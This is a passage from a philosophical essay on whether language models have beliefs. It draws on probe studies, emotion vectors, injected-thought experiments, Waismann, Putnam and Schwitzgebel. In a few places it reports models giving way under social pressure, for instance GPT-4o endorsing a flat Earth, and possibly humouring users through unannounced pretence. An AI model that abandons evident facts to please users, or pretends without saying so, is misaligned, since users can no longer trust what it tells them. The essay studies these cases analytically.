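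Chalmers's principle about desire favours this interpretation, since both programs act to bring about A. He thinks some such principle is probably part of what belief and desire are. Armstrong and Mindermann would call it a normative assumption, which any such inference needs and observation can't supply. The principle must allow exceptions, because people can act against their own wishes.

So the inspector could check what else the number affects. If A's low score also made the agent warn others about A and try to get A removed from the options, the score would look like dislike, and picking A would look like a malfunction. She could observe the warnings from behaviour, but she would need to inspect the program to see that the same number caused them. In a trained network, she would first have to find such a number, because training doesn't separate the values from the planner.

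### Whose belief it is

Even a state that passes tests for belief may represent what a character believes rather than what the model believes. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain how this could happen. A language model first learns to predict text that people wrote, and it can predict what a person will say or do more accurately if it represents that person's state of mind. Developers then train it to write the part of an AI assistant. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the model to a novelist and the Assistant (Claude, in Anthropic's models) to a character in the novel.

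Suppose a model is writing a story about a guard who wrongly thinks a door is locked. The model may have a state that represents the door as locked and shapes what the guard does. That state may even change when the guard tries the handle. It would then respond to evidence and guide action, as a belief does, but the model needn't share the guard's belief. An inspector could look for another state that represents the door as unlocked, and check whether the model uses it when writing about a character who knows the truth.

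The Assistant is a harder case, because the model plays it in most conversations. An actor playing a man trapped in a fire will still leave by the exit if the theatre really catches fire, so he has beliefs that the role doesn't control. If an inspector found no such beliefs in a model, and the Assistant's "beliefs" governed everything the system did, it would be hard to say what the pretence consisted of. A superficialist would probably say that the system simply has those beliefs.

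Beliefs can also differ between two conversations with the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, and asked for a probability five times after each round of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a case depended on which round of reasoning preceded them. So the claim "the model believes this player is probably the werewolf" may be true of one conversation and false of another.

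### Whether models believe their denials of sentience

Language models usually deny being sentient, which might be a belief or just a line that training taught them. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, used truth probes to check the denials of eight models. They wrote 51 general questions, such as "Is it true that you have subjective experiences?", and also asked each one about humans and about language models in general. These are the average probabilities of a "yes" for three of the models, when answering without written reasoning:

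| Model | Humans: model's answer | Humans: probe | Itself: model's answer | Itself: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The probes could have matched the answers by predicting what the model was about to say. To prevent this, Kaiser and Enderby trained them partly on prompts that told the model always to answer "yes" or always "no". When told to say "yes" to the questions about its own sentience, Qwen3-32B did so almost every time, but the probe's probability stayed below 0.25. Qwen3-32B also denied knowing about things like fraud and hacking, which it very probably does know about, and the probe gave a probability near 1 that it did.

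These results come from one of three kinds of probe. Another kind mostly followed the ordered answers, rising from about 0.15 to 0.79. Kaiser and Enderby had reasons to trust the first kind more, including its higher accuracy on questions with known answers. But even that probe may track what informed people say about language models, commonly that they aren't sentient.

Agreement between a model's answer and its probe also doesn't show that the model understood the question. GPT-OSS-20B gave an average probability of 0.56 to having senses such as hearing and smell, and its probe gave 0.63. The models' written reasoning suggests that they often took "you" in the questions to mean the user.

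The study supports at most the claim that if these models have beliefs, they probably believe that they aren't sentient, and their denials are sincere. This doesn't show whether they are sentient because, as Kaiser and Enderby note, a truthful system may know little about itself. In 2025, Berg and colleagues suppressed features linked to deception and role-play in a Llama model and found that it claimed to be conscious more often. This might suggest that its usual denials are lies, but Kaiser and Enderby reply that suppressing the features may have changed what the model believed.

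### Emotion concepts and preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues looked for states in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion words, such as "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. The researchers averaged the model's activations over those stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions. This gave them a direction, or vector, for each emotion.

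They then tested whether these vectors affect what the model prefers. They paired 64 activities in every possible way and asked the model which of each pair it would rather do. From its answers they gave each activity an Elo score, the rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities tended to score higher the more they activated the "blissful" vector (a correlation of 0.71) and lower the more they activated the "hostile" vector (−0.74).

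Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised the activity's score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. On the usual chess scale, a gain of 212 points would raise the rate at which the model picks an activity over a given alternative from 50 to about 77 per cent. Across 35 emotions, the vectors that correlated most strongly with preference also changed it the most.

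This shows that the vectors help cause the model's stated preferences, but not that an active "sad" vector means the Assistant is sad. The vectors respond to whichever emotion is relevant at that point in the text, including the user's, and don't by themselves track what any one character feels. Adding "blissful" might also work by making the activity seem more pleasant, which would be closer to changing a belief about the activity than to adding a desire.

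Sofroniew and colleagues say that the model has "functional emotions", meaning that emotion concepts lead the Assistant to behave as a person with those emotions might. They don't claim that it feels anything. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that human emotions have variable neural signatures, unlike the consistent ones found in Claude. This objection is weak if the same mental state can be implemented in different ways. The paper also objects that the vectors change the output without reorganising attention, decision speed and motivation as emotions do in animals. This objection is more serious because it concerns what the states do. The evidence therefore supports the claim that the model uses emotion concepts in forming the Assistant's preferences, but doesn't show that the Assistant has the emotions.

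### Reports of planted states

People usually can't check a model's reports about itself because they don't know what state the model is in. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models (2026)* describes experiments at Anthropic that solved this problem by putting the model in a known state. The researchers told a model that they might inject "thoughts" into its activations. On some trials they added a pattern for a concept, such as text in all capitals, and on control trials they added nothing. Models could sometimes detect the injection and name the concept.

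In one example, Claude Opus 4.1 immediately reported an injected thought about capital letters. The timing matters because if the model had already started writing about capital letters, it could have inferred the thought from its own words. It also described the thought as "overly intense", but according to the paper, this may be an embellishment prompted by the question.

Control trials are needed to tell whether a model's reports depend on the injection. If a model reported an injected thought on 30 of 100 injection trials and also on 30 of 100 control trials, its reports would be no evidence of an injection. If it never reported one on the control trials, each report would be strong evidence. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), a follow-up study, tells the model that half the trials are controls, and scores separately whether it notices an injection and whether it names the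 right concept. The separate scores are useful because injecting a concept can make a model more likely to write about it, so a model that guesses there was an injection might name the right concept without having noticed anything.

At most, the experiments show that some models can sometimes detect a planted state and correctly report what it is about. They don't show that the models' reports about ordinary states are reliable. They also don't test reports of attitudes, because a pattern for *all caps* is neither a belief nor a desire. A model might correctly report that *door* is active in it but be unable to report whether it believes that the door is open or wants it to be.

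### One belief, several goals

The best evidence that language models have states with the third mark of belief comes from the decisions that Smolin and Wilder asked for. In many of their questions, they kept the case the same and changed the goal. For example, they might tell a model that failing to vote out a werewolf is $r$ times as bad as voting out an innocent player. If the model thinks that the player is the werewolf with probability $q$, it should vote the player out when

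$$q > \frac{1}{r+1}$$

They set $r$ at 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the thresholds were about 33, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. A model with a credence of 15 per cent should vote the player out when $r$ is 9 or 19, but not when it is 2 or 4. They also stated the thresholds directly and described equivalent bets.

The strongest models acted at close to the right thresholds, however the decision was described. Weaker models often acted only at a higher probability when the same decision was described as a bet. Smolin and Wilder's statistical model still made accurate predictions about the strongest models when tested on a kind of question and a subject that hadn't been used to fit it. Asking one of the best models for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all its other answers combined.

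In these situations, the most capable models act as if they have a single degree of belief about each case and combine it with whatever goal they are given. This is better evidence of belief than a correct answer to a factual question, which a model might only be reciting. But the prompt supplied the goals, so the study gives little evidence of what the models want. The decisions were also answers to hypothetical questions, so a model might be working out what a sensible person with a certain belief would do, without holding that belief itself.

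### Giving way without evidence

Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, tested whether models hold on to beliefs that many other beliefs depend on. They challenged models on five facts: that the Earth is round, that people landed on the Moon, that evolution happened, that Madrid is the capital of Spain and that 2 + 2 = 4. In each conversation, they pressed the model for 20 turns without offering evidence about the fact itself. They appealed to friendship and trust in some turns, and in others argued that the model knows nothing beyond its training data and so can't be sure.

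They tested eight models available in October 2025 and eight successors available in February 2026, and ran each conversation five times. All the models endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgement at some point. The earlier models typically did so within three to eight turns. Some of the later ones resisted appeals to friendship but gave way to arguments about whether they could know anything. After agreeing that the Earth is flat, GPT-4o described a sun circling overhead like a lamp.

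Sokol and colleagues conclude that these facts weren't core beliefs for the models under the conditions they tested. Their scoring may understate how stable the models are. They counted a model as giving way at a turn if it did so in even one of the five runs, and their results don't separate suspending judgement from endorsing the falsehood. They also didn't put people through the same conversations.

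Sokol and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Smolin and Wilder's, but the two studies put models in very different situations. Smolin and Wilder gave models information about a case and asked for decisions, while Sokol and colleagues gave them reasons to say something other than what the evidence supports. A user's friendship isn't evidence about the shape of the Earth, so a model that sincerely changed its mind because of it would lack one of the marks of belief. But the model may only have been humouring the user. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers, but they accept that they couldn't rule out unannounced pretence.

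They suggest checking whether the model's internal representation of the fact changes when it gives way. This check might not be conclusive, because truth probes also reversed in the replayed conversation with the AI that calls itself a god. An inspector could also give the model a new goal within the same conversation. For example, if the model has claimed that the Earth is flat, the inspector could ask it for the shortest flight from Santiago to Sydney for a passenger who is really about to travel. If it still plans the route on a globe, its claim was probably a pretence.

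## Cases the concept of belief does not settle

People may disagree about what a system believes even when all of an inspector's tests give clear results. Two engineers might agree about every weight and activation in a language model, and about what it would write in reply to any prompt, yet one says it believes that Paris is in France and the other says it doesn't believe anything. If one of them is right but they can't tell which from their evidence, the evidence underdetermines the answer. If no fact makes either of them right, the answer is indeterminate, and further inspection can't settle the question.

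### Waismann's cat

In 1945 Friedrich Waismann asked how someone could verify the statement "There is a cat next door." She could go and look, stroke the animal and hear it purr. But if it later grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, she could call it either a cat with extraordinary properties or the first of a new species. The way people have used the word "cat" would not determine which was right. Waismann made the same point about gold, which seems to have a precise definition. If a substance passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new kind of radiation, people might have to change the definition.

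According to Shapiro and Roberts (2019) in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any non-linguistic fact determines whether the word applies. The philosopher J. L. Austin had a similar example, which Ogleznev (2022) discusses in *Friedrich Waismann’s Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*. Austin thought that if a goldfinch exploded or quoted Virginia Woolf, we wouldn't know what to say, and we wouldn't say that we had been wrong to call it a goldfinch.

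Open texture is easy to confuse with other reasons for doubt:

| Reason for doubt | Everyday or mathematical example | Example about belief | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Is every even number above 2 the sum of two primes? | Does the robot's route planner read the variable for the door? | A proof or a counterexample; a test of the planner |
| Ambiguity | Is she at the bank? | Does "believes" mean a standing belief or a judgement being made now? | Asking the speaker |
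| Vagueness | Is a man of 1.8 metres tall? | How high must a credence be to count as belief? | Agreeing on a boundary |
| Open texture | Is an animal that comes back from the dead a cat? | What does a network believe if it holds a thousand conversations at once and takes opposite sides in them? | A decision, until the next surprise |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that no investigation will show whether a man of 1.8 metres is tall. People can still agree to call men tall from 1.835 metres up, because they know where the doubtful cases are. They can't write a rule to exclude doubts that arise from open texture, because they don't know in advance what those doubts will be about.

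### What this does to a checklist

Waismann used open texture against the idea that a statement's meaning is the method of verifying it. He argued that people can't describe every situation in which they might use a word like "cat", so they can't define it completely and therefore can't conclusively verify statements that contain it.

An inspector can establish that a program meets all of McCarthy's conditions for a good account of its beliefs. But the conditions were written with certain kinds of system in mind, and checking that a new kind of system meets them can't establish that the list is complete for that kind.

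Shapiro and Roberts point out that open texture often shows up when an assumption speakers share turns out to be false. For most of history, the woman who produced the egg also carried the child. Once these could be two different women, it became pointless to ask which was the "real" mother. Speakers also assume that a believer is in one conversation at a time. One of McCarthy's conditions is that the beliefs be as consistent as possible. A network that takes opposite sides across a thousand conversations fails this condition if it is one believer, but may pass if each conversation has a separate believer. Someone could add a rule for counting believers, but the next unusual system may raise a question that the rule doesn't cover.

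Open texture is a problem only for conclusive verification. We can know that a car is a vehicle without a complete definition of "vehicle". Likewise, the open texture of "belief" is no reason to doubt that people have beliefs or that rocks don't.

Some concepts may also lose their open texture. *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories* gives the example of "computability", a once-open concept that mathematicians have sharpened into an arguably closed one. Engineers could do this for belief by stipulating a definition, as Halpern and Moses did for knowledge. They could then prove things about belief in the new sense, but people could still disagree about whether an unfamiliar system that met the definition believed anything in the ordinary sense.

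### Putnam's Oscar

Putnam used his robots with flip-flop 72 to argue that some questions about machine minds have no answer until people decide on one. He supposed that one of the robots, Oscar, obeys all the psychological laws that humans obey, and asked whether Oscar is conscious. By "conscious" he meant having feelings, thoughts, attitudes and character traits, so the argument covers beliefs as well as sensations.

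Putnam found no good argument that Oscar is conscious or that he isn't. People who say he isn't often point out that he is an artefact whose designer chose his behaviour in advance. But if humans discovered that they too were artefacts, and that their creators had anticipated every word they said, they wouldn't conclude that they had never been conscious. Some people who say Oscar is conscious claim that everyday psychological words get their whole meaning from a theory of behaviour that is as true of him as of humans. Putnam replied that "I am in pain" would then be a hypothesis, which could turn out to be false because there was no such thing as pain.

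The philosopher Paul Ziff suggested to Putnam that Oscar can't be conscious because he isn't alive. If a gardener took apart what looked like a flower and found gears and tiny furnaces, she would call it a clever mechanism and not an unusual plant. Putnam agreed about the flower, but thought people judge plants by their structure because plants don't do much. With something that talks and acts like a person, the organisation of its behaviour matters much more. He thought structure and behaviour conflict as criteria in Oscar's case, which explains why people on both sides find their answer obvious.

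Putnam argued that humans have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of their linguistic community, and that until they do, "Oscar is conscious" is neither true nor false. He rejected the view that Oscar either is or isn't conscious and nobody can find out which. He imagined that the robots build machines of their own, called ROBOTS. A robot philosopher who knows everything about how ROBOTS work might still wonder whether they have "sensations". Putnam thought humans would see that the robot had no further fact to discover, although its question is grammatical and it can picture either answer. He concluded that humans are in the same position when they ask whether robots are conscious.

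Putnam recommended saying yes, because he thought discriminating between beings by whether their bodies are soft or hard was as silly as discriminating by skin colour.

The story about the ROBOTS is less convincing for sensations than for beliefs. Someone who thinks consciousness is a further fact about humans may think it is a further fact about robots and ROBOTS too, and that the robot philosopher is asking a good question. It is harder to say what a further fact about belief would be, once everyone agrees about how Oscar reasons, what he says and what he would do. (A theory on which belief requires consciousness would bring the problem back.)

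Putnam's argument that people may choose whether to call a robot conscious covers only robots that share human psychology. Berk objects in *Putnam’s Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds* that people could then choose to call a carved stone conscious too, but a stone shares none of that psychology. No language model is known to share all of it. Many disagreements about today's models are therefore still about facts, such as whether a model would answer the same way tomorrow, and it would be premature to settle them by decision.

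### Concepts that work only within limits

McCarthy reached a similar conclusion about belief without discussing consciousness. In *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979), he objected to what he called a "Socratic inquisition", the demand for a way to tell whether any sentence about beliefs is true in any possible state of the world. He thought no such way exists, because concepts like belief have meaning only within approximate theories. Anyone who applies them outside those theories has to improvise, because people's shared understanding of such a concept can be extended in more than one way, or perhaps not at all. He thought it was wrong to conclude from this that the concept is meaningless in ordinary use.

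His position resembles Waismann's, but on his view an inspector can also ask whether a system is still within the range where the approximate theory works. If predictions based on the system's supposed beliefs and goals are still accurate, she has reason to keep using the theory. If they start to fail, she may have reached the theory's limits, and she needn't explain the failures by attributing some peculiar belief to the system.

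McCarthy also thought that Dennett expected too much of a system before attributing beliefs to it. He wasn't convinced that attributing beliefs always requires attributing goals, and guessed that it is reasonable to attribute much less complete sets of mental states than Dennett did. He compared the thermostat to the number 1. Someone might leave 1 out of the number system to persuade a sceptic that numbers are useful, but this would make the theory of numbers worse.

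### People who half believe

Humans, as well as unfamiliar machines, present difficult cases. In *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, Schwitzgebel imagines Ben, who reads an email saying that the bridge he takes to work will be closed for a month. Ben realises at once that he will need another route. The next morning he drives to the bridge anyway, remembers the email when he sees it, and does the same thing the day after. He also forgets to allow extra time for the journey.

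In *In Between* (2001), Schwitzgebel says that someone like Ben is in an "in-between state of belief", where it isn't quite accurate to say either that he believes the bridge is closed or that he doesn't. If a colleague asked Ben at lunch whether the bridge was closed, he would say yes without hesitation, and he wouldn't accept an even bet that it was open, so a middling degree of belief doesn't describe him either.

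*knowledge is capacity belief tendency* (2010) suggests that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. On this view, Ben knows the bridge is closed because he has the capacity to respond correctly to the closure, even when he fails to. To believe it, he would have to generally act and think as if the bridge were closed, which he does only some of the time.

Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2010) describe a student, Kate, who feels she is guessing when she correctly gives the date of Queen Elizabeth's death in an exam, and Juliet, who has an implicit bias against black people. According to *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, philosophers disagree about what Juliet believes. Darrell Rowbottom suggests that she alternates between believing that the races are equally intelligent and believing that they aren't. Aaron Zimmerman argues that she consistently believes they are. They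 can agree on everything Juliet says and does and still disagree about what she believes, so a complete record of a machine's behaviour may not settle similar disputes about it.

### Belief with an asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects people to talk about what AI systems believe long before anyone knows whether those systems are conscious. As he counts conscious experience as part of belief, he proposes a substitute, "belief*", which requires only the right tendencies to behave and to enter states that can be described by their effects on behaviour. A language model has the belief* that Paris is the capital of France if it meets conditions roughly like these:

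- It consistently says so when asked directly.
- It often says so, or something consistent with it, when this is relevant to other things it is writing.
- It rarely denies it, claims not to know it, or denies its obvious consequences.
- It commonly draws conclusions from it when they matter to what it writes next.
- These tendencies are fairly stable unless it gets new evidence.

Schwitzgebel considers the vagueness of words like "often" and "rarely" an advantage, because everyday talk of beliefs and personality traits is vague too. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then listed the elements and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He thought models of that time had no beliefs* about such things but probably had beliefs* about Paris. Newer models may well have beliefs* about the periodic table,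 but the conditions would apply to them in the same way.

Schwitzgebel also imagines a nursing robot that left some pills in a drawer. Someone moves them while the robot is away, and at pill time it goes to the drawer, finds it empty and asks whether anyone has moved them. Most people would say the robot thought the pills were in the drawer. Schwitzgebel himself thinks a robot with no conscious experiences would be at best an in-between believer, though a perfect example of a believer*. But he expects people to drop the asterisk eventually, so that "believe" changes its meaning and only philosophers still wonder whether the robot really believes anything.

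### Whether science could find out

Others would say the two engineers disagree only because nobody yet knows enough about belief. If belief is a natural kind, as water is, it has a nature that scientists can discover, and a system either has beliefs or doesn't. This view fits with Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, who hold that a science of belief must describe its underlying architecture.

Apparent open texture can turn out to be ignorance, as it did with gold. Chemists now define gold as the element whose atoms have 79 protons, so a substance made of such atoms is gold whatever radiation it gives off. That seems to answer Waismann's question. Many philosophers think that natural-kind words have no open texture, because speakers leave the difficult cases to future scientists.

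Shapiro and Roberts are less sure. They ask what determines whether a word is meant to name a natural kind, and whose intention counts. They point out that people classify things for different purposes. A cook groups tomatoes with lettuce and a biologist groups them with oranges, and neither is mistaken. People might likewise group believers one way to predict behaviour and another way to study brains. The philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko thinks the ordinary concept of belief does assume stored internal states that cause behaviour. Schwitzgebel replies that the concept contains conflicting strands and can be made precise in several ways.

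The natural-kind view would gain support if one kind of mechanism explained why the marks of belief occur together in people, other animals and neural networks. Disrupting that mechanism should then affect how a system draws conclusions, responds to evidence and pursues new goals together. The view would lose support if researchers kept finding systems with only some of these abilities, produced by unrelated mechanisms.

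Results so far are mixed on whether the marks of belief occur together. The strongest models in Smolin and Wilder's study seemed to use one degree of belief for many kinds of question and goal, which suggests that some of the marks do. But when researchers altered a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the change affected only some of its answers. Neither result shows that people and models share a mechanism.

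Even a clear discovery might not settle how to use the word "belief". Mineralogists found that what people called "jade" was two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, and jewellers went on using the word for both. If scientists found one mechanism in humans and a different one in language models that did most of the same things, people would still have to choose whether to call both "belief".

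### A report on a mixed case

Suppose a delivery company uses a language model to answer drivers' questions, plan routes and estimate arrival times. The model receives a message that the Mill Lane bridge is closed. It then tells people that the bridge is closed and sends vans another way, but its arrival times assume that the vans can cross. When a driver asks, "Can I get over the river at Mill Lane today?", it often says yes. The manager wants to know whether the model believes the bridge is closed.

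The inspector should first look for evidence she may be missing. The driver's question might have confused the model, so she tries other wordings. The arrival times might come from a separate program that never received the message, so she checks that the model itself produces them. She then tests Schwitzgebel's conditions, looks for an internal state that carries the information, and alters it to see what changes. These are her imaginary results:

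| Condition | Result | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Says so when asked directly | "Closed" in 99 of 100 answers | Yes |
| Uses it when planning | 97 of 100 van routes avoid the bridge; 88 of 100 arrival times assume it is open | In part |
| Rarely denies it | Denies it in 41 of 100 answers to reworded questions | No |
| Draws obvious conclusions | Predicts more traffic on the next bridge in 72 of 100 answers | In part |
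| Stays stable without new evidence | Direct answers don't change after 20 turns of unrelated conversation | Yes |
| Responds to new evidence | Direct answers and routes change when a message says the bridge has reopened | Yes |
| Has an internal state that carries the information | A probe finds one, and does much worse on a control task | Yes |
| Uses that state | Altering it changes the direct answers and the routes, but not the arrival times | In part |
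| Has relevant conscious experiences | No accepted test | Unknown |

Her report could read:

The van-routing system has an internal state that carries the information that the bridge is closed. This state affects its direct answers and its routes, which reliably account for the closure. But the system doesn't use the state to estimate arrival times, so those estimates are unreliable on this point, and it often contradicts itself when drivers word the question differently. It meets some conditions for believing that the bridge is closed and fails others, and these results do not settle whether it believes this.

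Inspectors who favour different theories of belief could all agree with this. One might add that the system believes the bridge is closed but often fails to apply the belief, as Zimmerman might say of Juliet. Another might call it an in-between case. If knowledge is a capacity, the system may know that the bridge is closed without fully believing it.

The system denied the closure in 41 of 100 reworded answers, but the inspector shouldn't report this as about 60 per cent confidence. We would expect a system with a credence of 0.6 to use it for both routes and arrival times. This one plans routes as if it were nearly certain of the closure and estimates arrival times as if it had never heard of it. Reporting a plain "yes" would also mislead the manager, who might then trust the arrival times, while a plain "no" might make him check every route by hand.

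### Better and worse decisions

Even where the concept of belief does not settle a case, some decisions about how to use the word are better than others. In 2006 astronomers voted that Pluto is not a planet. Measuring Pluto could not have settled the vote. But they had discovered Eris, which is about the same size, and it would have been arbitrary to call one a planet and not the other. Putnam's point about hard and soft bodies rests on the same standard, that a decision should treat similar cases alike. Someone who says that the delivery system has no belief because it sometimes contradicts itself should be ready to say the same of a person who does so equally often.

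A decision about what counts as belief should lead people to expect the right things. In *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2017) considers people who sincerely agree that the working poor deserve as much respect as the well paid, but who don't treat them that way. He prefers a definition on which these people don't fully believe it to one on which sincere agreement is enough, because his definition directs attention to how they live, which is what matters most. For the same reason, we should not say that an AI system believes whatever it says when asked directly. If the system dispatches vans, its manager cares at least as much about where it sends them as about what it says.

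Besides extending the word "belief" to robots or refusing to, people can use it in more than one sense or invent new terms, as they did with "gestational mother". The new term "belief*" has the advantage that people can apply it to a robot without implying that the robot feels anything. Under Putnam's proposal, by contrast, accepting Oscar as a member of the community settles together whether he has beliefs, feelings and perhaps rights. If people drop the asterisk, as Schwitzgebel expects, they may also start to assume that a robot with beliefs has feelings.

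Putnam thought it fortunate that philosophers in 1964 could discuss these questions impartially, before any robots existed to demand civil rights. Impartial discussion is harder now that companies sell AI systems. A developer might like to say that its model "believes" what it tells customers, then argue in court that a false statement by the model was only text. Anyone who decides how to use the word "believes" should state the conditions for using it in advance and apply the same conditions in court as elsewhere.
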